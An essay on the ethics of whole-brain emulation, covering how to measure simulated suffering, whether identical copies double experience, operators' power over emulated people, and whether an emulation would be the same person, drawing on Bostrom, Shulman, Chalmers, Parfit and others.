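Suppose 10,000 people live at a speed ratio of 10. In one outside year, they live:

10,000 × 10 × 1 = 100,000 simulated years

If a simulation runs 10,000 people at ten times outside speed, a fault that causes constant pain in 1 percent of them for one outside year makes 100 people suffer for ten years each, or 1,000 years in total. A high speed ratio also leaves less time for repairs. At a ratio of 1,000, a fault that lasts from Friday evening to Sunday evening outside lasts about five and a half years for the people inside.

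This calculation measures suffering in simulated time. Shulman and Bostrom think this is the right measure, and most people would probably agree. Mogensen disagrees in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, arguing that a pain is not worse just because it feels longer, if its intensity and clock time are the same. If only outside time counts, the 100 people suffer for 100 years in total instead of 1,000.

Mogensen begins by asking what it means for a pain to *feel* long. It can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who is in pain for six minutes is no better off for thinking it was five. He considers two theories:

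- *Time feels slower when thoughts speed up compared with outside events.* People often report this in car accidents. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because other thoughts are moving faster at the same time.
- *Experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames feel like more time.* Mogensen thinks extra frames might make pain worse if the person is unconscious between frames, because packing the frames closer together fills more of the time with pain. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, this can multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x. With equal frames and gaps, it could never more than double, even at a speed ratio of a million.

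The case for simulated time relies on a different thought experiment, in which a program simulates the whole life of a woman called Simone. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but she has exactly the same experiences in both. Since she can't tell the difference, it seems strange that one life could contain far more pain than the other.

Mogensen replies that two experiences can be indistinguishable from the inside without being equally bad. A mind with almost no memory might feel a steady pain for one second, or the same pain for two. Every moment of the shorter pain can be paired with a moment of the longer one that feels exactly the same, but the longer pain is surely worse.

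This example is not much like Simone's case, because two seconds of steady pain in an ordinary brain involve about twice as much brain activity as one second. The slow run of Simone's life involves no more simulated brain activity than the fast one, since it goes through the same states and just spends longer on each.

Counting outside time also, oddly, makes the amount of pain depend on how an operator slows the program. An operator could halve Simone's speed by making every step take twice as long, or by running each step at full speed and pausing before the next. If she feels nothing during the pauses, the first method doubles her pain and the second adds none, even though her brain goes through the same states at the same average rate. In a comment on Mogensen's summary of his paper, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a reader points out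 that lowering a processor's clock speed mostly lengthens the wait between steps, which makes it more like pausing.

For these reasons, simulated time looks like the better measure for emulations, though the question is still open. Even an operator who was inclined to agree with Mogensen should take speed seriously. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that simulated time is what counts and an 80 percent chance that outside time is. In the example above, the expected amount of suffering is:

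0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 280 years

At a speed ratio of 1,000, the same calculation gives about 20,000 years, and almost all of that comes from the possibility she thinks less likely. Running people slowly is risky too, because at a ratio of 0.01, one simulated hour of pain takes 100 outside hours and could be 100 times as bad if outside time is what counts.

### Do identical copies double an experience?

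Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share a single one, which he calls Unification. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would not be a reason to avoid making the copy.

Bostrom finds this very hard to accept. He adds that the universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. If so, Unification implies that nobody could cause any new pain. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a story in which surgeons gradually swap all the parts of two identical brains. Bostrom replies that there could be two separate experiences throughout the operation.

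Bostrom's argument shows that Unification conflicts with ordinary ethics, which doesn't quite show that it is false. But the ethical argument matters a lot for someone deciding whether to copy a person in pain.

People who begin as copies soon have different experiences, and then they count separately even under Unification, so the dispute is mainly about backups and repeated runs. Engineers sometimes run the same calculation on two computers and compare the results to catch mistakes. If the 10,000 people in the example had a backup running in step with them, the suffering would total 2,000 years under Duplication instead of 1,000.

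A design based on another of Bostrom's thought experiments might avoid this. He imagines splitting every wire of a computer lengthwise. The halves remain one computer as long as current can flow between them. Once insulation separates them completely, they can respond independently, and there are two computers and two experiences. But if each basic component has a duplicate and their signals merge before the next component, there is still only one experience, because a single component is too simple to support an experience. On this account, engineers could check for errors without creating a second sufferer if they compared the duplicates after every basic operation, but not if they compared two separate computers once a day.

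Bostrom also argues that a computer may produce a fractional number of experiences. If its parts are unreliable but happen to produce the right results, it may be neither clearly running the program nor clearly failing to. He suggests that such a machine could produce, say, 0.85 of an experience. There would be less of the experience, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do, but it would feel no fainter.

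Duplication also affects what an operator can undo. If a fault causes a month of pain, the operator can return everyone to a saved state and run the month again without the fault. Nobody will remember the pain, but it still happened. The same reasoning applies to pleasure, so running one happy day a thousand times would produce a thousand happy days. Some people will think the repeats add very little, but they would then need to explain why repeated pain still counts in full.

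### The power of the operator

Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that someone could create, imprison, abuse and kill digital minds inside a single computer without anyone outside knowing. Much of this would take only ordinary commands for managing software.

Pausing a simulated person causes no suffering while it lasts. It harms her because of what she misses and because she cannot ask anyone to restart her. If nobody has both a duty to resume her and the money to do it, an indefinite pause is hardly different from deletion.

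*Deletion* could become routine. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase outdated minds, because an operator can replace one immediately with a newer version that earns more on the same hardware. An operator with 1,000 workers who replaced them all every week would delete 52,000 a year. Each might be mature and capable of living for centuries. If it is bad to die young when a long life was possible, this would be a great harm, even if none of them felt any pain. (Whether a person survives through a copy is a separate question.)

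*Copying* can bind someone to an agreement that benefits only the original. Suppose a woman agrees that a copy of her will do a dull job for a year. Afterwards, both remember agreeing, but only the copy has to do the work. The copy may see the bargain differently once she knows she is the copy. Consent would protect her better if she could withdraw it after the copying.

Bostrom and Shulman think that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they don't think consent is enough, because a developer could design minds to agree to almost anything, or one unusually compliant person could copy himself into a huge exploited workforce.

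An operator could also get consent from an ordinary emulated person by asking repeatedly. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of agreeing each time, depending on her mood and how the operator phrases the request. Whenever she refuses, the operator returns her to a saved state and tries again. The chance that she agrees at least once in 60 attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If an operator reset a simulated person after each refusal and asked again until she agreed, she would remember being asked once and saying yes. A record of her answer would therefore be weak evidence of consent unless it also included the erased attempts.

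### Proposals for protecting simulated people

Bostrom and Shulman offer their proposals tentatively and do not fully endorse them. Several apply directly to a simulated society:

- Two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.
- Developers should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.
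- Nobody should create suffering minds for entertainment.
- Governments should regulate copying. Otherwise, anyone with enough hardware could create enough voters to win an election.
- Society should be able to inspect any computer that can run such minds, including private ones, and may need a service similar to child protection.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that one being deserves less moral consideration than another only if they differ in some relevant way. There could be AI systems that do not differ from humans in any relevant way, and these would deserve equal status. An emulated person is an obvious candidate, though someone who thinks that only living things can have experiences would see a relevant difference.

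Equal status does not settle how many votes a group of copies should have. Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of illegally made copies, to remove the incentive for making them. But this would punish the copies for something their creator did. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related copies might share some rights. If a thousand new copies shared one vote, each would keep a small say and the creator would gain nothing. The arrangement would become less fair as the copies grew apart and began to disagree.

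*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that the proposals are too conservative and treat digital minds too much like humans, as if a declaration of human rights needed only a few changes to cover them. This is a good objection for minds with unfamiliar desires, or for programs where it is unclear what counts as one individual. It is weaker for emulated people, who would begin with human memories, fears and attachments. Human rights are a sensible starting point for them, with additional rules about copying, pausing and saved states.

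Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds' claims on resources could be much stronger than those of humans, partly because some digital minds might get more well-being from the same resources and partly because there could be so many of them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that this confuses individuals with groups. The distinction matters here because an emulated person with ordinary human feelings may have no stronger claim than anyone else, while ten thousand of them together could have a stronger claim than the company that runs them.

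The proposal for inspections has dangers, since an official who can read every private computer can also read every simulated mind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that reports any crimes and then deletes its memories of the visit. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. The inspector might be conscious, in which case it would need protection too. Anyone who changed its code could gain access to the whole simulated population.

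The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski also thinks that protecting emulated people depends mainly on designing good institutions, but he prefers several competing institutions to a central authority. A resident who disliked her operator could move to another one. But the old operator could secretly keep a copy of her, and she would have no way to check. Someone would still need to be able to inspect the old operator's computers to protect any such copy.

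## Would an emulated person be the same person?

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, so they also disagree about whether a person could survive as an emulation. If survival requires a living brain, a scan that destroys the brain kills the person, however good the emulation is. If survival requires only that the person's memories, beliefs and character continue, the emulation might be the same person, but two emulations would then have an equal claim to be that person.

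Whether an emulation stays the same person as it changes is a separate question. People often say that someone "became a different person" after an illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that this assumes she still exists, because only someone who still exists can have changed. Philosophers call being the same individual *numerical identity*. Identical twins could match in every detail and still not be numerically identical, because they are two people.

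This question matters most if emulations are conscious. If they feel nothing, being emulated is a poor way to survive on almost any theory of personal identity.

### One scan and two emulations

Suppose Ruth has her brain scanned by a method that destroys it. The operator starts two emulations from the scan at the same moment, on opposite sides of a simulated town. Both wake up remembering Ruth's life, and each believes she is Ruth. Their neighbours call them East and West.

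On the *biological view*, a person lasts only as long as her living body or brain, so Ruth died during the scan, and East and West are new people who remember her life. This view fits every real case so far. It also avoids having to count two thinkers in Ruth's chair. The living animal there has a working brain and seems to think, so if Ruth were something other than that animal, both of them would be thinking. Brain transplants are harder for the view to explain. If surgeons moved Ruth's brain into another body, most people would expect her to wake up there, but anyone who identifies her with the whole organism has to say that she is the body left behind without a brain.

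On the *psychological view*, a later person is Ruth if a chain of mental causes links the two. Her memories, beliefs and intentions on Monday produce most of those she has on Tuesday, and so on. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century hold some version of this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they disagree about whether copying a brain's state into something else is the right kind of link. If it is, a single emulation would be Ruth. Two emulations lead to a contradiction:

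If Ruth = East and Ruth = West, then East = West.

But East and West are two people, who can sit in different rooms and think different thoughts.

The usual repair is a *non-branching rule*, under which a later person is Ruth only if nobody else continues her psychology at the same time. Ruth then survives if the operator starts one emulation and ceases to exist if he starts two. The philosopher Olson objects in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that the second emulation has no effect on the first, so it is hard to see how starting it could end anyone's life. He adds that, under this rule, Martians could end his existence in mid-sentence by secretly scanning his brain and running the copy. The rule also implies that if the operator ran East alone for a year and then started West from the old scan, Ruth would cease to exist at that moment without East noticing anything.

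David Lewis instead suggested that two people had been there all along, sharing a body and every thought until the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This removes the contradiction, but it makes the number of people who shared Ruth's body in childhood depend on what an operator did decades later.

Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, accepted that neither of the two would be the original but denied that this matters. He thought people have reason to want someone in the future to continue their memories and character. Normally they get this by continuing to exist, but Ruth would have two such successors without continuing to exist herself. The case for his view is strong. If Ruth knows that the operator will start East, she has no obvious reason to pay him to leave West switched off, yet the non-branching rule implies that the payment would save her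 life. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* explain that Parfit also thought some questions about identity have no definite answer.

Supporters of *branching identity* say that Ruth continues in both. Carboncopies defends this view for scans that leave the brain intact, and rejects the common assumption that the stream of consciousness stays in the original brain while a new one begins in the emulation. In one version of the view, a branch counts as Ruth if it inherits at least half of her psychological structure.

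To avoid the contradiction, supporters must use "same person" to mean something other than being one single thing. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the distinction between a type and its tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. But a theory on which only the type matters would leave out what East would lose if the operator deleted her. A novel survives when someone burns one copy, whereas East would lose everything, even with West alive and well.

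| View | One emulation, brain destroyed | Two emulations, brain destroyed | One emulation, brain intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Ruth dies | Ruth dies | Ruth lives on in her brain, and the emulation is someone else |
| Psychological, with the non-branching rule | Ruth survives | Ruth ceases to exist | Ruth ceases to exist |
| Parfit's | Ruth has what matters | Ruth has what matters, twice | Ruth has what matters, twice |
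| Branching identity | Ruth survives | Ruth continues in both | Ruth continues in both |

The last two views lead to nearly the same conclusion, that Ruth should care about what happens to both emulations. The case of two emulations counts heavily against the non-branching rule, but it helps her much less in choosing between Parfit's view and the biological view, because both are consistent when applied to it.

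Olson has another objection, which needs only one emulation. He imagines that two societies each have a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica instead of Wittgenstein himself, because the questioning may be traumatic and he has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself to attract visitors. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing, so nothing could make one result the original and the other a replica. Olson takes this as a reason to doubt that uploading could move anyone into a computer. Someone who agrees with Parfit could accept that there is no important difference between the two results. The British plan would then be no kinder than the Austrian one, because whoever wakes up would have all the memories and fears that made the questioning seem cruel.

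### Replacing a brain slowly

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sets out one argument that destructive scanning kills and another that it doesn't.

The pessimistic argument begins with a scan that leaves the brain intact. Afterwards there are two people, BioDave in the original body and DigiDave in a computer. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. If so, destroying the original brain should not turn the copy into Dave.

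The optimistic argument uses gradual replacement:

1. Each month, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with circuits that work in the same way.
2. Changing 1 percent of a brain doesn't seem enough to end a person, so he is still Dave after the first month, and after each later one.
3. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial, and he is still Dave.
4. The surgeons could do the same in hours, minutes or seconds. An instant replacement is only the fastest version, so Dave should survive that too.

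One reply is that many small changes can add up to a large one, so Dave might survive to a lesser degree after each replacement. Chalmers answers that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them. He thinks the best pessimistic reply is that the partly replaced brains carry Dave's identity forward, while an instant scan has no such intermediate stages. Similarly, a duplicate ship built from scratch is arguably a new ship, even if a ship can remain the same one while its owners replace every plank.

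In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes added a twist to the ship of Theseus that also applies here. Suppose the surgeons keep every neuron they remove and later reassemble them into a working brain. Two people would then have a claim to be Dave, one through the gradual process and the other through the original matter. Gradual replacement therefore still allows branching, though it makes a second claimant much harder to produce.

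Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the safest kind and is reasonably confident that people would survive it. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to try it. Nobody has a way to replace a living brain neuron by neuron, and the established method of mapping a brain is destructive because it starts by slicing the brain up.

Other philosophers are also divided. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about *teletransportation*, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would die. Among those who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who favoured a biological view. Some of those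 who chose survival might still doubt that a person would survive uploading, because teletransportation produces a living body and uploading does not.

### Are memories in the brain's structure?

On the psychological view, an emulation can be Ruth only if it has her memories. A scan of a preserved brain records the brain's structure but not its activity, so the emulation can have her memories only if that structure stores them.

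There is good evidence that lasting memories don't depend on continuous activity in the brain. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites patients who kept their long-term memories after surgeons cooled their brains until electrical activity stopped. Blocking protein production can disrupt a memory while it is forming, but had no effect on recall when researchers waited at least six days after training to block it. It is less certain which structures hold the memories. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

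Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of the 312 who responded, 33 were specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 were listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly.

Respondents then estimated how likely a brain successfully preserved with chemical fixatives and cold was to retain "sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41 percent, but few people may have held that view, because the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median reflects disagreement between optimists and pessimists more than shared uncertainty.

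Respondents also estimated the probability that an emulation based on a preserved animal brain could reproduce the original animal's memory-related behaviour. The median estimate was 40 percent if researchers had only general data on how that species' neurons behave, and 62 percent if they had also recorded the animal's own brain cells. The lower figure is more relevant to people, since nobody can record a whole human brain cell by cell.

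The results have several limits:

- Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of those did not finish.
- The question assumed ideal preservation, whereas a brain that someone donates after death has usually already begun to decay.
- It did not separate memories of events from memories of skills.
- One of the researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving people for the future.

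More fundamentally, the survey measured only opinion. People who rated themselves as experts on memory storage gave much the same estimates as everyone else, which suggests they have no decisive evidence that the others lack. An emulated animal that remembered a maze the original animal had learned would be far more persuasive evidence.

### What a less faithful emulation would lose

Even if Ruth's memories were all stored in her brain's structure, the software that traces her neurons could miss some synapses. Linssen and Koene compare the possible effect to retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury.

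A model without long-term plasticity would have the opposite problem. Both 2025 scenarios that estimate the computation for a human brain leave out this plasticity. According to *Evolution of memory system‐related genes*, short-term memory lasts up to about half a minute and needs no new proteins, while long-term memory requires gene activity, new proteins and new synaptic connections. An emulation whose synapses never changed might remember Ruth's wedding and follow a sentence to its end, but forget a visitor soon after he left the room.

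The nearest human case is Henry Molaison, known in research as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories of events. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he did not recognise researchers who had worked with him for decades. He could also learn some skills. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over three days without remembering that he had practised.

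An emulated person with fixed synapses would be worse off than Molaison, because she could not gain even that kind of skill. Nothing she did on Tuesday would affect her on Friday. If the operator reset her to the original scan every night, she would lose almost nothing she would otherwise have kept. East and West would hardly diverge, even after decades, because they could not learn different things.

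Ruth could lose skills in a new body. *NF-KappaB in Long-Term Memory and Structural Plasticity in the Adult Mammalian Brain* distinguishes declarative memory, which covers events and facts such as a lecture someone attended, from non-declarative memory, which covers skills such as riding a bicycle. If Ruth was a pianist and her simulated hands have different proportions, she might remember every concert she gave and still play badly. The loss would be permanent unless her emulated brain had the plasticity to relearn the skill through practice.

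Hormones could change an emulated person's temperament, for example by making a patient woman irritable. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body would itself change people's personality, needs and goals. They suggest testing an emulation immediately after the upload, before life in the new world changes the person. The tests would then be more likely to pick up faults in the copy.

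On the psychological view, a person survives most of these losses. Nobody concluded that Molaison had ceased to exist, and people remain the same people after adolescence changes their hormones and temperament. Ruth would still be Ruth if she lost her new memories, her piano playing or her patience, because she would keep most of her earlier beliefs, memories and attachments. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even the replacement of her whole way of thinking, if it happened gradually and each stage continued the one before.

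Losing most of her old memories and character at once is different. An emulation with a generic human mind and none of Ruth's past would not be Ruth on any of the four views. The psychological view has to set a threshold somewhere between that and a perfect copy, and any threshold can be arbitrary. The branching version requires half of her psychological structure, so Ruth would survive as an emulation with 51 percent of it but not as one with 49 percent, even if the two behaved much the same. Parfit's view handles this better, because what matters can come in degrees.

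On the biological view, none of these losses affects whether the emulation is Ruth, because Ruth died when she was scanned. The same view implies that a living person would survive all of them. It leaves open what would make an emulation the same person over time. If it is the hardware, moving the emulation to a new computer would kill that person. If it is the pattern of mental causes, the psychological view is right about emulations, though it might still be wrong about human beings.

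### Sharing a town with a copy

Suppose East and West can learn normally. Ruth left a house, a debt, a husband and several promises, and both emulations remember all of them as their own.

In Chalmers's example, BioDave naturally keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he seems to be Dave. Ruth's brain is gone, so neither of her successors has the better claim, and it seems fair for them to share her house equally. They should also share her debt, since the lender would otherwise collect it twice. Either woman could fulfil Ruth's promise to return a borrowed book, but a promise to keep a secret has to bind both, because either could break it. Ruth would do well to settle such matters before the scan, when she has equal reason to care about both successors.

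*Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also applies its account to moral and legal responsibility. If Ruth stole money before the scan, East and West both remember stealing it, and on a branching view both might be guilty. But two full prison sentences would double the punishment for one theft. If West steals something a year later, East has no part in it.

Ruth's husband has a harder problem, because he cannot treat East and West as one woman for long. East may nurse him through an illness while West travels, and within a few years they will know him differently. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human ('Mind Uploading')* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) relates uploading to the idea that identity is socially constructed. Acceptance by family and neighbours could reasonably decide who is still married to him, but Ruth can't learn from it, before the scan, whether she will experience anything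 afterwards.

East and West might want to merge again. Suppose each has changed 1 percent of her 10¹⁴ synapses since the scan, or 10¹² of them. If the changes fall at random, the number that both have changed is:

10¹⁴ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10¹⁰

A program would have to choose between two values for each of these 10 billion synapses. The real number would probably be higher, because similar experiences are likely to change the same circuits. Even changes to separate synapses could interfere with each other, since a memory may depend on many synapses working together. Nobody knows how to combine two brains' learning without damaging both.

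A successful merger would reverse the original puzzle, because the merged woman could not be numerically identical to both East and West. On Parfit's view, each would keep most of what matters if the two were still alike when they merged. If East had stayed with Ruth's husband and West had married someone else, the merged woman would remember loving two men and might have to leave one of them.

Deleting one of them would be technically easier, but it becomes harder to justify as time passes. On Parfit's view, deleting West an hour after the scan would be much like making her forget an hour, because almost everything else about her continues in East. Deleting her after ten years would destroy friendships, skills and plans that exist nowhere else. The same reasoning applies to backups, which Linssen and Koene expect operators to offer at different intervals. If East's computer failed and the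 operator restored a copy from the previous week, Parfit could say that she had lost a week of her life and kept the rest.
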